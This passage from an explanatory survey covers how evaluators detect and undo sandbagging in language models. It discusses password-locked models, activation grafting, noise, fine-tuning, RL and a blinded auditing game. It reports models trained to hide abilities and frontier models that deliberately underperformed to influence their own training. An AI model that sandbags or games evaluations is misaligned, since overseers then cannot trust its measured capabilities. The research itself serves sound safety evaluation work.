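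Writing code is a harder test, because a program usually takes many tokens and one mistake can break it. Le and colleagues trained models to write good solutions to short Python problems when they saw a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tested the solutions by running them. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models that specialize in code. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39%, and the same graft lowered the score with the password by 22 percentage points. Just setting the coordinate to zero recovered more than 90% in two of the code models, which suggests that these locks were fairly simple. The results narrow, but don't overturn, Hofstätter and colleagues' earlier finding that only fine-tuning worked on code.

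A password is an artificial switch, so Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make a model sandbag whenever the prompt indicated that it was being evaluated. They varied the wording of this cue in training and tested with unseen wording. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it, and grafting recovered 99% of the difference. Two other models gave similar results. However, in three of the four runs where the model wrote free text instead of a single answer letter, no graft restored the ability without damaging fluency.

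### Choosing the layer

A graft at the wrong layer may do nothing. Le and colleagues added layers one at a time, up to five, each time choosing the one that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to those of the honest run. This requires honest runs but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The table compares their choice of layers with two alternatives that use the same directions.

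| Model and cause of sandbagging | Five chosen layers | Five random layers | All candidate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, password | 100% | 74% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, password | 99% | 82% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | 80% | 35% | 53% |

More grafting is not necessarily better, probably because each graft also disturbs the rest of the computation.

The same three researchers proposed an explanation in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. In their account, early layers detect the cue to underperform and write a signal along v, and a later layer reads this signal and sets the answer. A graft made too early fails because later layers write the signal again, and one made too late fails because the answer is already stored in other coordinates, where changing v no longer affects it. A single graft should work only after the last write and before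 the answer is set.

To estimate where the model commits, they compared activations on different questions, leaving out the coordinate along v:

ρ = average distance between questions with the same answer letter / average distance between questions with different letters

A ratio near 1 means the activations do not yet reflect the answer. Once the model has chosen, the activations for questions with the same answer letter move closer together and the ratio falls. The researchers took the layer with the largest drop as the point where the model commits to an answer, and used the layer with the largest write to estimate where the writing ends.

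A graft at one layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. These runs covered three models and included sandbagging from prompts, passwords and reinforcement learning. The layer with the largest write, which a tester can find without trying any grafts, was a good guide to the best layer to graft (correlation 0.84). In one Llama-3-8B run, writing peaked at layer 15 and the answer appeared near layer 22. Grafting at any single layer from 11 to 19 worked, which fits the account only roughly.

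Grafting worked less well in some runs. In one Qwen2.5-7B run, the model began to commit near layer 24 but was still writing the signal at layer 26. The best single graft recovered 44%, five grafts recovered 76%, and grafting every candidate layer recovered 95%. In one password-locked Mistral-7B run, the writing and the commitment were spread over the same fifteen layers, and grafting all the candidate layers recovered only 16%. Someone who did not know the password might have concluded from this result that the model had little hidden capability.

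### One direction for each way of sandbagging

An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding knowledge about biological weapons will have trouble getting honest answers on that subject. It would help if v could be computed from honest answers about something harmless instead. Le and colleagues trained models to hide their ability on two sets of questions at once, computed v from one set, and tested the graft on the other. The sets included school science and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

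| Qwen2.5 model | Graft from the same question set | Graft from a different set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99% | 98% |
| 3B | 95% | 92% |
| 7B | 94% | 91% |
| 14B | 87% | 97% |

A random direction recovered about 6%. The steering direction seems to represent that the model is holding back rather than the knowledge it withholds, since a direction derived from school science restored hidden answers about hazardous biology.

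This result is less surprising because one password controlled both sets of questions and the model learned them together. A single switch for both is about the simplest mechanism such training could produce. When Le and colleagues moved a direction between models they had locked separately, recovery fell to between 48% and 76%. That is still far above chance, but an evaluator relying on it would seriously underestimate the model's capability.

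Transfer between different ways of sandbagging was much worse. In four models, the researchers took a direction from a version prompted to answer incorrectly and applied it to a password-locked version of the same model. This recovered about 0% of the gap, compared with 96% to 104% when the direction came from the same kind of sandbagging. Applying the password-lock direction to the prompted version worked a little, but unreliably. The password-lock direction was nearly perpendicular to both the direction from prompting and the one from reinforcement learning.

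The coordinate along v can also serve as a detector, with the same limitation. A detector built on school science questions separated honest from sandbagging runs almost perfectly on WMDP. On a different kind of sandbagging, it scored 0.42 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who finds the direction by telling a model to sandbag therefore cannot assume that it will also reveal sandbagging the model learned in training. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the choice of questions, since nobody would know how a real sandbagging model came to sandbag.

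### Noise and other interventions

A method from 2024 adds noise to the model's weights and needs no honest runs. It should work if sandbagging is more fragile than the ability it hides, because noise would then disrupt the sandbagging first. In the original experiments, noise raised the scores of some models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, which distinguished them from ordinary models.

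Later results are mixed. Noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap in the eleven password-locked models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried noise on four larger models prompted to sandbag. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Told to sandbag | With noise |
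|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% |

Adding random noise to the weights of two password-locked Mistral models left their accuracy at about 16%. Starting each model's response with a phrase that committed it to the correct answer raised accuracy to 50% and 57%.

The threshold suggests why noise works poorly on trained locks. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B example, the coordinate has to move by about 59. The model's activations have 1,536 coordinates, so a random vector typically has only about 1/39 (1/√1,536) of its length along any given direction. Random noise in the activation would need a length of about 2,300 to reach the threshold, 24 times the change a graft makes, and half the time it would push the wrong way. Noise in the weights acts through every layer and is harder to analyze, but it also mostly disturbs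 things unrelated to the lock. Prompted sandbagging may be easier to disrupt because its honest coordinate was near zero in the models Le and colleagues studied, so weakening the signal could be enough.

How much noise helps also depends on the task. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, added noise to activations instead of weights. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to answer like a toddler who is bad at counting, noise helped a lot if the model had to answer arithmetic questions immediately, but only moderately if it could reason in writing. Roger then tried a password-locked model on 32 competition math problems that required written reasoning. Noise didn't help at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 even the best of 100 random vectors helped only slightly. Noise has more chances to cause a mistake in a long answer, and Roger considered it especially unpromising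 for eliciting complicated behaviors that span many tokens.

A vector found by search can outperform a random one. In a comment on Roger's post, the developer of the method for finding vectors with large downstream effects reported one that raised a password-locked math model's score from 3% to 23%.

Another approach is to switch off some of the attention heads, the units that make up attention in each layer. Niyigaba and colleagues measured how strongly the heads' outputs varied together across questions, once while the model was honest and once while a prompt made it sandbag. They then zeroed the output of the heads that had become most disconnected from the others under the sandbagging prompt, at the last token of the prompt. In one comparison on MMLU, this raised accuracy to 53% for Mistral-24B and 65% for Qwen3-32B, while switching off random heads left them at 22% and 27%. On a much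 larger set of 13,228 questions, Mistral gained only 12 to 18 percentage points. Accuracy when the models were honest fell by at most 1.25 points in the four models tested.

A final approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. People or other models can then label the features. In 2025, researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag on WMDP and steered it with 15 hand-picked features, including one whose label described misrepresenting one's own ability. The best feature recovered about 25% of the gap. The labels were a poor guide to which features would help, since a feature for Japanese emoticons did and some features for accuracy and good performance did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found suspicious features in two sandbagging models, related to hedging,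 refusal and programming errors, but left steering with them to future work.

### Scores that overstate recovery

The sparse autoencoder's 25% recovery may not be evidence of hidden knowledge in Llama. The model scored 58.6% when answering honestly and 15.6% when sandbagging, so recovering a quarter of the gap brings it to about 26%. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Because the sandbagging model avoids correct answers, an intervention that only made it guess at random would recover 22% of the gap. Guessing may also partly explain the 33% that Mistral-24B reached with noise, but it cannot explain grafting results above 90%.

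Scoring can also mislead when recovery is much higher. Forced-choice scoring of a multiple-choice question compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, so it does not require the model to write anything sensible. This made little difference for the password-locked models. When they had to write out their answers, recovery was 93% to 101% across four models.

Researchers train circuit-broken models specifically to resist elicitation. On one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap under forced choice. But the grafted model wrote mostly incoherent text, scoring 0.45 for coherence compared with about 1 when it had the password. When Le and colleagues counted only coherent answers, the recovery was 35%. Which figure is better depends on the question. The forced-choice result is evidence that the model still represents the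 knowledge, while the incoherent text suggests that someone who stole the model and grafted it would get little practical help.

On circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built themselves, grafting failed even under forced choice, with a recovery of −11%. More elaborate fixed edits also failed, including one that reproduced the honest coordinate along v almost exactly but recovered nothing. The researchers think that later layers keep reapplying the suppression, so an edit made once gets undone. The models still had the ability, since they scored within 4 percentage points of the original when given the password. This is the clearest case where the failure of many different edits would have been bad evidence that a model lacked an ability.

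### Finding a direction without honest runs

Grafting requires runs in which the model is reliably honest. If a model never behaves honestly, there are no such runs to record, and the direction has to come from another source. *Activation Flow*, a September 2026 follow-up, uses an answer key instead of honest runs.

The method looks for a single vector x that pushes the model toward the right answer on all of k labeled questions at once. For each question, the target keeps the scores of the wrong options and puts the correct one 5 points above the highest of them. The method then moves x toward the targets in small steps. At each step it uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each answer score changes when each coordinate of x changes:

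J · (change in x) = desired change in the scores

Many changes satisfy this equation, because an activation has thousands of coordinates and each question has only four scores. The most successful version used only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores, and it did not hit the targets exactly. With 40 labeled questions, it scored 84% on those questions and 85% on new ones. A version that hit the targets exactly scored 92% on the labeled questions but only 61% on new ones, evidently because it had fitted peculiarities of the 40 questions.

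The tests covered three models with two locks each. On average, the five-direction version raised accuracy on new science questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models. The method needed one vector shared between questions. A vector made from a single question in one Qwen lock mostly encoded the letter of the answer, and the model then gave that letter for 65 of 100 new questions.

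The new directions were nearly perpendicular to those from honest runs, even in models where both worked. They also opened two locks that grafting from honest runs could not, reaching 72% and 82% where the honest graft scored at most 3%. This is further evidence that an intervention can succeed without reproducing the internal process the model uses when it is honest. That is mostly good for evaluators, since there may be many ways to open a lock. But the method has worked only on multiple-choice science questions, and it requires correct answers.

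### Edits that contain no answers

These experiments strongly support the weak form of the reweighting claim, in which steering supplies no information about the task. Le and colleagues computed v from questions outside the test, without using correct answers, and made the same change for every test question. Switching off attention heads is an even simpler case, because it only removes part of the model's computation. The interventions only stopped something else in the model from overriding the correct answers.

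Models built to hide a capability provide almost no evidence about the strong form, in which steering can only do what some prompt could also do, because researchers built them so that a prompt would unlock them. The prompt either includes a password or leaves out an instruction or an evaluation cue. In their study of where to graft, Tan, Le and Williams-King saved what the attention layers had stored about a password and inserted it into runs without one. This has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt, and it restored the full ability even in circuit-broken models. A wrong password in the same format worked just as well, so the prompt does not have to be exactly right.

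An evaluator without access to the activations could therefore, in principle, have unlocked the password-locked models by guessing the format. Access gave an advantage only if the evaluator had honest behavior to copy or correct answers to fit. To test the strong form, researchers would need a model with a known ability that no prompt they can find elicits.

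## Fine-tuning models built to hide a capability

Fine-tuning requires correct answers, whereas grafting usually requires honest runs to copy. For models built to hide a capability, one correct answer is often enough. Le and colleagues matched the results of fine-tuning with a graft that does not change the weights, but in November 2026 Niyigaba and colleagues still described supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted elicitation method.

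Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, came up with the idea of locking a model with a password. Its post *Password-locked models* proposed studying such models to see how well evaluations work on a model that performs below its ability, and how well an organization could hide what its models can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* followed with experiments in 2024.

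### How few demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French-English dictionary. The ability is hidden if such a prompt exists but the tester does not know it. A password-locked model fits this definition by construction.

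Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. After locking each model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which are example problems with good answers, to try to restore its hidden performance without the password. They used separate problems for locking, restoring and testing, so a model could not score well by remembering answers.

| Task | Problems | Source of demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
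|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Competition math | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | GPT-4 | A few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Answer key | A few hundred |

On the three writing tasks, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than fine-tuning on four. One solved problem does not provide the solutions to thousands of others, so nearly all of the restored ability must already have been in the weights.

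In their commentary on the experiments, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations because each answer carries so little information. A choice among four letters contains at most two bits, while a program or a worked solution has many tokens. A single demonstration with the answer B is consistent with both answering correctly and always choosing B.

Poor demonstrations limited recovery, no matter how many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell far short of their performance with the password. The researchers point out that this weakens some real evaluations, including one of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the error-explaining task, even GPT-4 demonstrations did not fully restore performance, probably because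 the locked model could not imitate them well. Performance recovered almost fully when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate when given the password.

One result suggests the locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, the locked model's score rose slightly after fine-tuning on poor answers. These answers came from the weak model it imitated by default and were no better than its own, so the training seems to have disturbed the lock by accident. The effect was small and was strongest after four times as many passes over the data as in the main experiments, so it explains little of the main result.

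### Transfer between subjects

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested on the others. In competition math, the restored ability carried over perfectly between branches such as algebra and geometry, and between difficulty levels. On MMLU, transfer was usually good but varied by subject. Demonstrations of coding or math also helped restore the other ability in a model that hid both.

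Transfer also worked when each subject had its own password, which is more surprising because separate passwords might be expected to produce separate locks. But some of this transfer may reflect weaker locks, since these models scored higher without the password and lower with it, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart.

A capability could also be hidden without a literal password. In one variation, the model solved math problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions restored its performance in Spanish, although the model had seen none during locking.

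All these models learned their abilities first and the lock afterward, and a lock added late may be unusually shallow. To check this, the researchers trained small models with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some learned the task and the lock together from the start. They needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterward to recover to the same extent, though the total was still small. The task is far simpler than the ones evaluators care about, but the result gives some reason to expect that an ability hidden since early training would take more work to restore.

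### Why reinforcement learning needs a success

For some tasks, people can recognize a good answer but cannot write one. RL is the obvious alternative to demonstrations for these tasks, but it can only reinforce outputs the model produces during training.

Expert iteration is one of the simplest methods that Greenblatt and colleagues tested. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 attempts with the highest rewards. If fewer than 64 attempts succeed, they fill the remaining places with randomly chosen failures.

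| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes in 640 attempts | Chance of any success in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 57% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.064 | 0.08% |

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, nearly all of the first training set is correct. If the chance is 0.01%, the first round will probably train the model entirely on its own mistakes. All 50 rounds together produce 32,000 attempts, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would most likely never appear.

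The experimental results were consistent with this. RL recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. It was much less effective on competition math, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never found a correct solution. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens. Fine-tuning first on a few solutions of middling quality helped a lot, because RL then had some successes to reinforce.

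GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, has the same dependence in a particularly clear form. It gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. If all four attempts are identical, they earn identical rewards, so each reward minus the average is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

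Four different wrong answers give training nothing to reinforce if each earns zero. Rewarding partial success can help. If a program that passes five of ten tests earns more than one that passes three, training can reinforce the better program even though neither is right. This may be why Jang and colleagues found it harder to build models that resist RL on tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions.

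Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the training data, not the model, supplies the answer. The loss, −log p(y|x), is largest for the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so even a one-in-a-million answer produces a large update toward it.

### Models that stayed low under reinforcement learning

In the 2024 experiments, RL failed only when the locked model was extremely weak at the task. Jang and colleagues asked whether RL could also fail on a model that is otherwise competent. They built versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that underperformed on particular tasks, then rewarded them for doing well.

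| Task | Result of RL | Result of supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing efficient GPU code | Stayed low for over 500 steps | Not tested |
| Python programming | Stayed low | Recovered in about 100 steps |
| Biology questions with a search tool | Accuracy fell | Recovered in 10 steps |

The Python model passed about 65% of tests in ordinary use and about 20% in the situations where it underperformed. The biology model's accuracy rose from 80% to 98% with supervised examples. RL improved the same model in situations where it was not underperforming, so the RL procedure itself worked.

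RL restored performance in other models. On GPU code, a model that had only been instructed to underperform regained its full performance within 100 steps. A less thoroughly trained version of the Python model also recovered, as did one version of a biology model without the search tool, which went from 25% (the score for guessing) to over 50%. RL can therefore work against sandbagging, but a flat reward curve doesn't show whether an ability is missing or hidden.

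The supervised results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than a real case. Jang and colleagues trained the biology model on 2,560 examples of complete, honest work, and they call the experiment a sense check because such examples may not exist for the abilities that worry evaluators. The Python result is more useful because its examples came from a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. Those examples were filtered for good performance, and they still restored the larger model to its ordinary level. In the 2024 experiments, training on Llama 7B's demonstrations fell short of that level, perhaps because many of them were wrong.

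Jang and colleagues also looked for the behavior in twelve frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. The models answered virology questions after finding files about their own training. Another model judged that the models deliberately underperformed to influence that training in 17.9% of cases when the files gave the least information and 23.3% when the files gave the most. When similar information came in the prompt, the behavior was rare without further encouragement. Many models reasoned about underperforming but didn't do it, so the researchers concluded that these models mainly lacked the propensity. More recent models may differ. The training experiments also covered only one family of models and one RL algorithm.

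### The auditing game

All of these experimenters knew which models were hiding a capability, but evaluators do not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a blinded test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran in 2025 with the research organization FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five.

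The red team chose five tests: general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges that required tools, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Of the two sandbaggers, Cedar underperformed on many of the tests and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, although some had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. For comparison, the blue team had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest.

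In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading its answers, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models. In the first phase of the harder final game, the team had 160 person-hours and could read answers, change prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The team reported its confidence that each model was sandbagging. A classification was correct if that confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

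| Model | Truth | Confidence after phase 1 | Confidence after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the 90% rule, but the rule does not explain why the team wrote after the first phase that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

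Much of the first-phase evidence was misleading. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team was 95% sure it was sandbagging. They had expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated tool that analyzed Baobab's answers flagged the model's science score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

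Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried example answers and sixteen system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Many prompts, including apparently random ones, improved benign models as much as sandbaggers or more. The team correctly suspected Oak after an 8-point gain on the hacking challenges, but the same reasoning also led it to make false accusations.

### What one demonstration restored

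In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which they did not have time to train. They trained each model repeatedly on one correct demonstration of a test and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

They also ran out of time to set up training on the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak sandbagged. Instead, they trained Oak on reasoning and programming demonstrations, which did not improve its hacking. More access to the model reduced their confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, partly because they took the failed training as evidence that it had no hidden hacking ability.

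After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The AI Security Institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reports that training on one example from the relevant test restored full performance in every instance.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, responded very differently to training on one test and measurement on another. Training on a science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training on a reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, explain that training on one sandbagged task often removed sandbagging on others, while training on tasks the model was not sandbagging generally did not.

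This also helps explain why Oak's results differ from the 2024 results. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training transferred well between subjects, but their models were hiding ability in all of those subjects. Training Oak on demonstrations of a task on which it already does its best is unlikely to change how it behaves on hacking. An evaluator worried about a particular dangerous ability therefore cannot rely on training the model on a safer task to reveal it.

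The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on some locked models in earlier research. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but none of the models improved, and performance declined on most tests. Cedar and Oak underperformed by giving worse answers rather than by refusing.

### Restoring performance without detecting sandbagging

An evaluator who only wants a model's best score can train every model on a demonstration, whether or not it is sandbagging. To identify a sandbagger, the evaluator also has to know how much an honest model would gain from the same training. In the game, that was often a lot:

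- Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it.
- The trusted Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks, whether it trained on a reasoning demonstration or a programming one.
- Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

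Keeping the highest-scoring version also inflates the gains somewhat, because it favors versions that scored well by chance. On 100 questions with 50% accuracy, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points.

Oak's score, by contrast, rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password, so the gap recovered, R, is about 2.7, or 270%. The training must have done more than remove the lock, perhaps by drawing out ability that the password left unused or by teaching Oak something about the task. Had training restored only the 13 hidden points, Oak would have looked much like Baobab.

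Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers train models on the evaluation task itself, because this removes sandbagging even if nobody can tell where it is. The institute still wants to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways.

### Noise, probes and autoencoders

After the game, the researchers tested whether adding noise to the weights would have helped. They measured an improvement ratio:

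ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 elsewhere. For a model that scores 50% without noise, these ratios correspond to scores of 54.7% and 51.9% with noise. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped considerably. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 by chance because it uses the best of several noise levels. Noise typically doubled accuracy in models that had only been told to sandbag, so results on those models would have made the method look much more effective than it was on Cedar and Oak.

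The blue team's best evidence in the first phase came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. These probes were trained to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. Cedar's activations scored high for dishonesty on many tests, and later analysis confirmed that the scores dropped when Cedar received its password. The team had this evidence during the game but did not trust it enough to act on it.

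The team had some reason to doubt the probe results. Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probe. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. On Oak, one probe produced patterns nobody could interpret, and its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well overall. They detected Cedar's sandbagging on hacking and tic-tac-toe but missed it on the reasoning test, and they did not detect Oak's.

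Sparse autoencoders were even harder to judge. The two sandbagging models had suspicious features, but so did the original Llama-3.3-70B, from which the researchers had made both. The original model's most active feature on the tests was labeled as being about refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything, so a blinded evaluator could easily have accused it of sandbagging too. Another feature, for acknowledging possible mistakes, was more active in Cedar during tests, but its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging. The researchers remained divided on whether autoencoders would have helped.

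### How far the results extend

Both groups warn that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag without being explicitly trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models learned a simple rule from explicit examples of good and bad answers. The good answers may therefore be unusually prominent in the model and easy to bring back.

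Roger and Greenblatt add that a model with its own reasons to sandbag might influence what it learns from training. It could perform well on the demonstrated problems while continuing to sandbag elsewhere, a possibility the password experiments did not test. They expect the RL results especially to be too optimistic for a model that is trying to hide its abilities. But they also note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, which would make restoring performance easier. They consider their results a moderate reason to doubt that scheming models could sandbag effectively on tasks like these.

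Detection could be easier or harder in a real case. Taylor and Bloom note that the red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models never had to decide when to do it. A model that had to decide this while answering might reveal its reasoning in writing. The game involved only one blue team and ten models, counting the trial, so its results cannot provide a detection rate.

The best method in the game also requires training access and perfect demonstrations, which evaluators may not have. Outside testers often cannot train the models they examine, and nobody can write a perfect demonstration of an open-ended research project. RL could replace the demonstrations, but only if someone can judge the results reliably and the model sometimes succeeds. Otherwise, evaluators would have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the effect transfers, an approach that failed with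 Oak.

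## Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

Researchers who lock a model with a password can check what it can do by using the password, but nobody has such a check for an ordinary model. If an ordinary model's score on a dangerous task rises from 10% to 40% after training, the model may have had the ability already, or the training may have taught it. Several tests can help an evaluator decide which, though each has exceptions.

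### How much the training had to supply

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from its training data. Before the model trains on an example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. They add up these surprises over one pass through n examples, then subtract what the fully trained model would need for n new examples:

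EDL = total surprise during the first pass − n · (final model's average surprise on new examples)

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. If one model drops to 0.2 bits after a single question, its total loss is 2 + 999 × 0.2 = 201.8 bits. Its EDL is 1.8 bits, the excess over 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, its loss averages 1.1 bits per question, and its EDL is about 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed about 500 times as much information.

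*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to several families of language models, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of trained weights. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap. Changing so few weights can add little new skill, so most of that improvement probably came from abilities the pretrained model already had.

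But a small amount of information can also teach a model something new. If a cipher shifts every letter by the same unknown number of places, one decoded word reveals the shift for every later message. A model that already knew how to decode such ciphers would still learn the shift from that word.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) describes an unusually clear case of teaching. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict the four outputs of a small neural network from its four inputs. The network's weights were random, so the function could not have appeared in Qwen's pretraining data. Qwen needed 50,000 examples, each seen five times, to reach an R² of 0.92, meaning that its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. By contrast, one demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

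On the same task, learning a format can look like learning a skill. Before training, only 3 of the model's 3,000 answers consisted of four whole numbers. One version learned to give four numbers every time, but its R² stayed at zero. Counting valid answers would have shown a rise from 0.1% to 100%.

### Untrained problems, weaker models and hidden answers

If training on a few problems improves performance on very different ones, the ability was probably latent. Success on new problems of the same kind is weaker evidence, because well-taught skills generalize too. For example, the model that learned the random network succeeded on inputs it had not seen, although it certainly had not known the function beforehand. To be strong evidence of a latent ability, the gain has to extend beyond what the training examples could plausibly have taught.

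An evaluator can also give the same training to a weaker model. Dubiński and colleagues had models count how often a letter occurs in a list of words and answer with just the number. Training raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%, and direct training raised Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B's from 9.8% to 80.9%. Nemotron's starting accuracy was close to the 9.1% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, since the eleven possible counts were equally common in the test. Because training produced a large gain even in a model that had shown almost no sign of the skill, Qwen's gain is poor evidence that it could already count letters. The comparison is imperfect, because Nemotron may have been able to count letters before training by writing out its work.

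Another test is whether the training data contained the answers. A model that outperforms the source of its demonstrations cannot only have copied them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, locked models did better than the weak model they learned from. When the demonstrations come from a stronger model, an evaluator might search them for solutions to the task.

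Such a search can miss relevant training data. Dubiński and colleagues had the letter-counting model answer 11,000 unrelated instructions and removed any text about counting or spelling. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on these answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. When they trained only the attention weights in both models, it reached 59.8%. Training on the original Qwen's answers to the same instructions left accuracy at 26.6%.

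This effect, called subliminal learning, transferred part of the random network. The second model was trained only on word lists and ordinary answers without digits, plus the first model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. No reader would have found the function in that text, but the second model reached an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best straight-line prediction. The letter-counting skill did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron, so an evaluator can probably reduce this problem by using demonstrations from an unrelated model.

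### Looking for the answer in many samples

It is more direct to look for correct answers in the original model's own output. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%. Its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The score for a test is the average over its problems. If a trained model reliably solves problems that the original model solves once in a hundred attempts, training may only have made existing solutions more frequent.

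Researchers have used this test mostly on RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in math, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 olympiad-level math problems.

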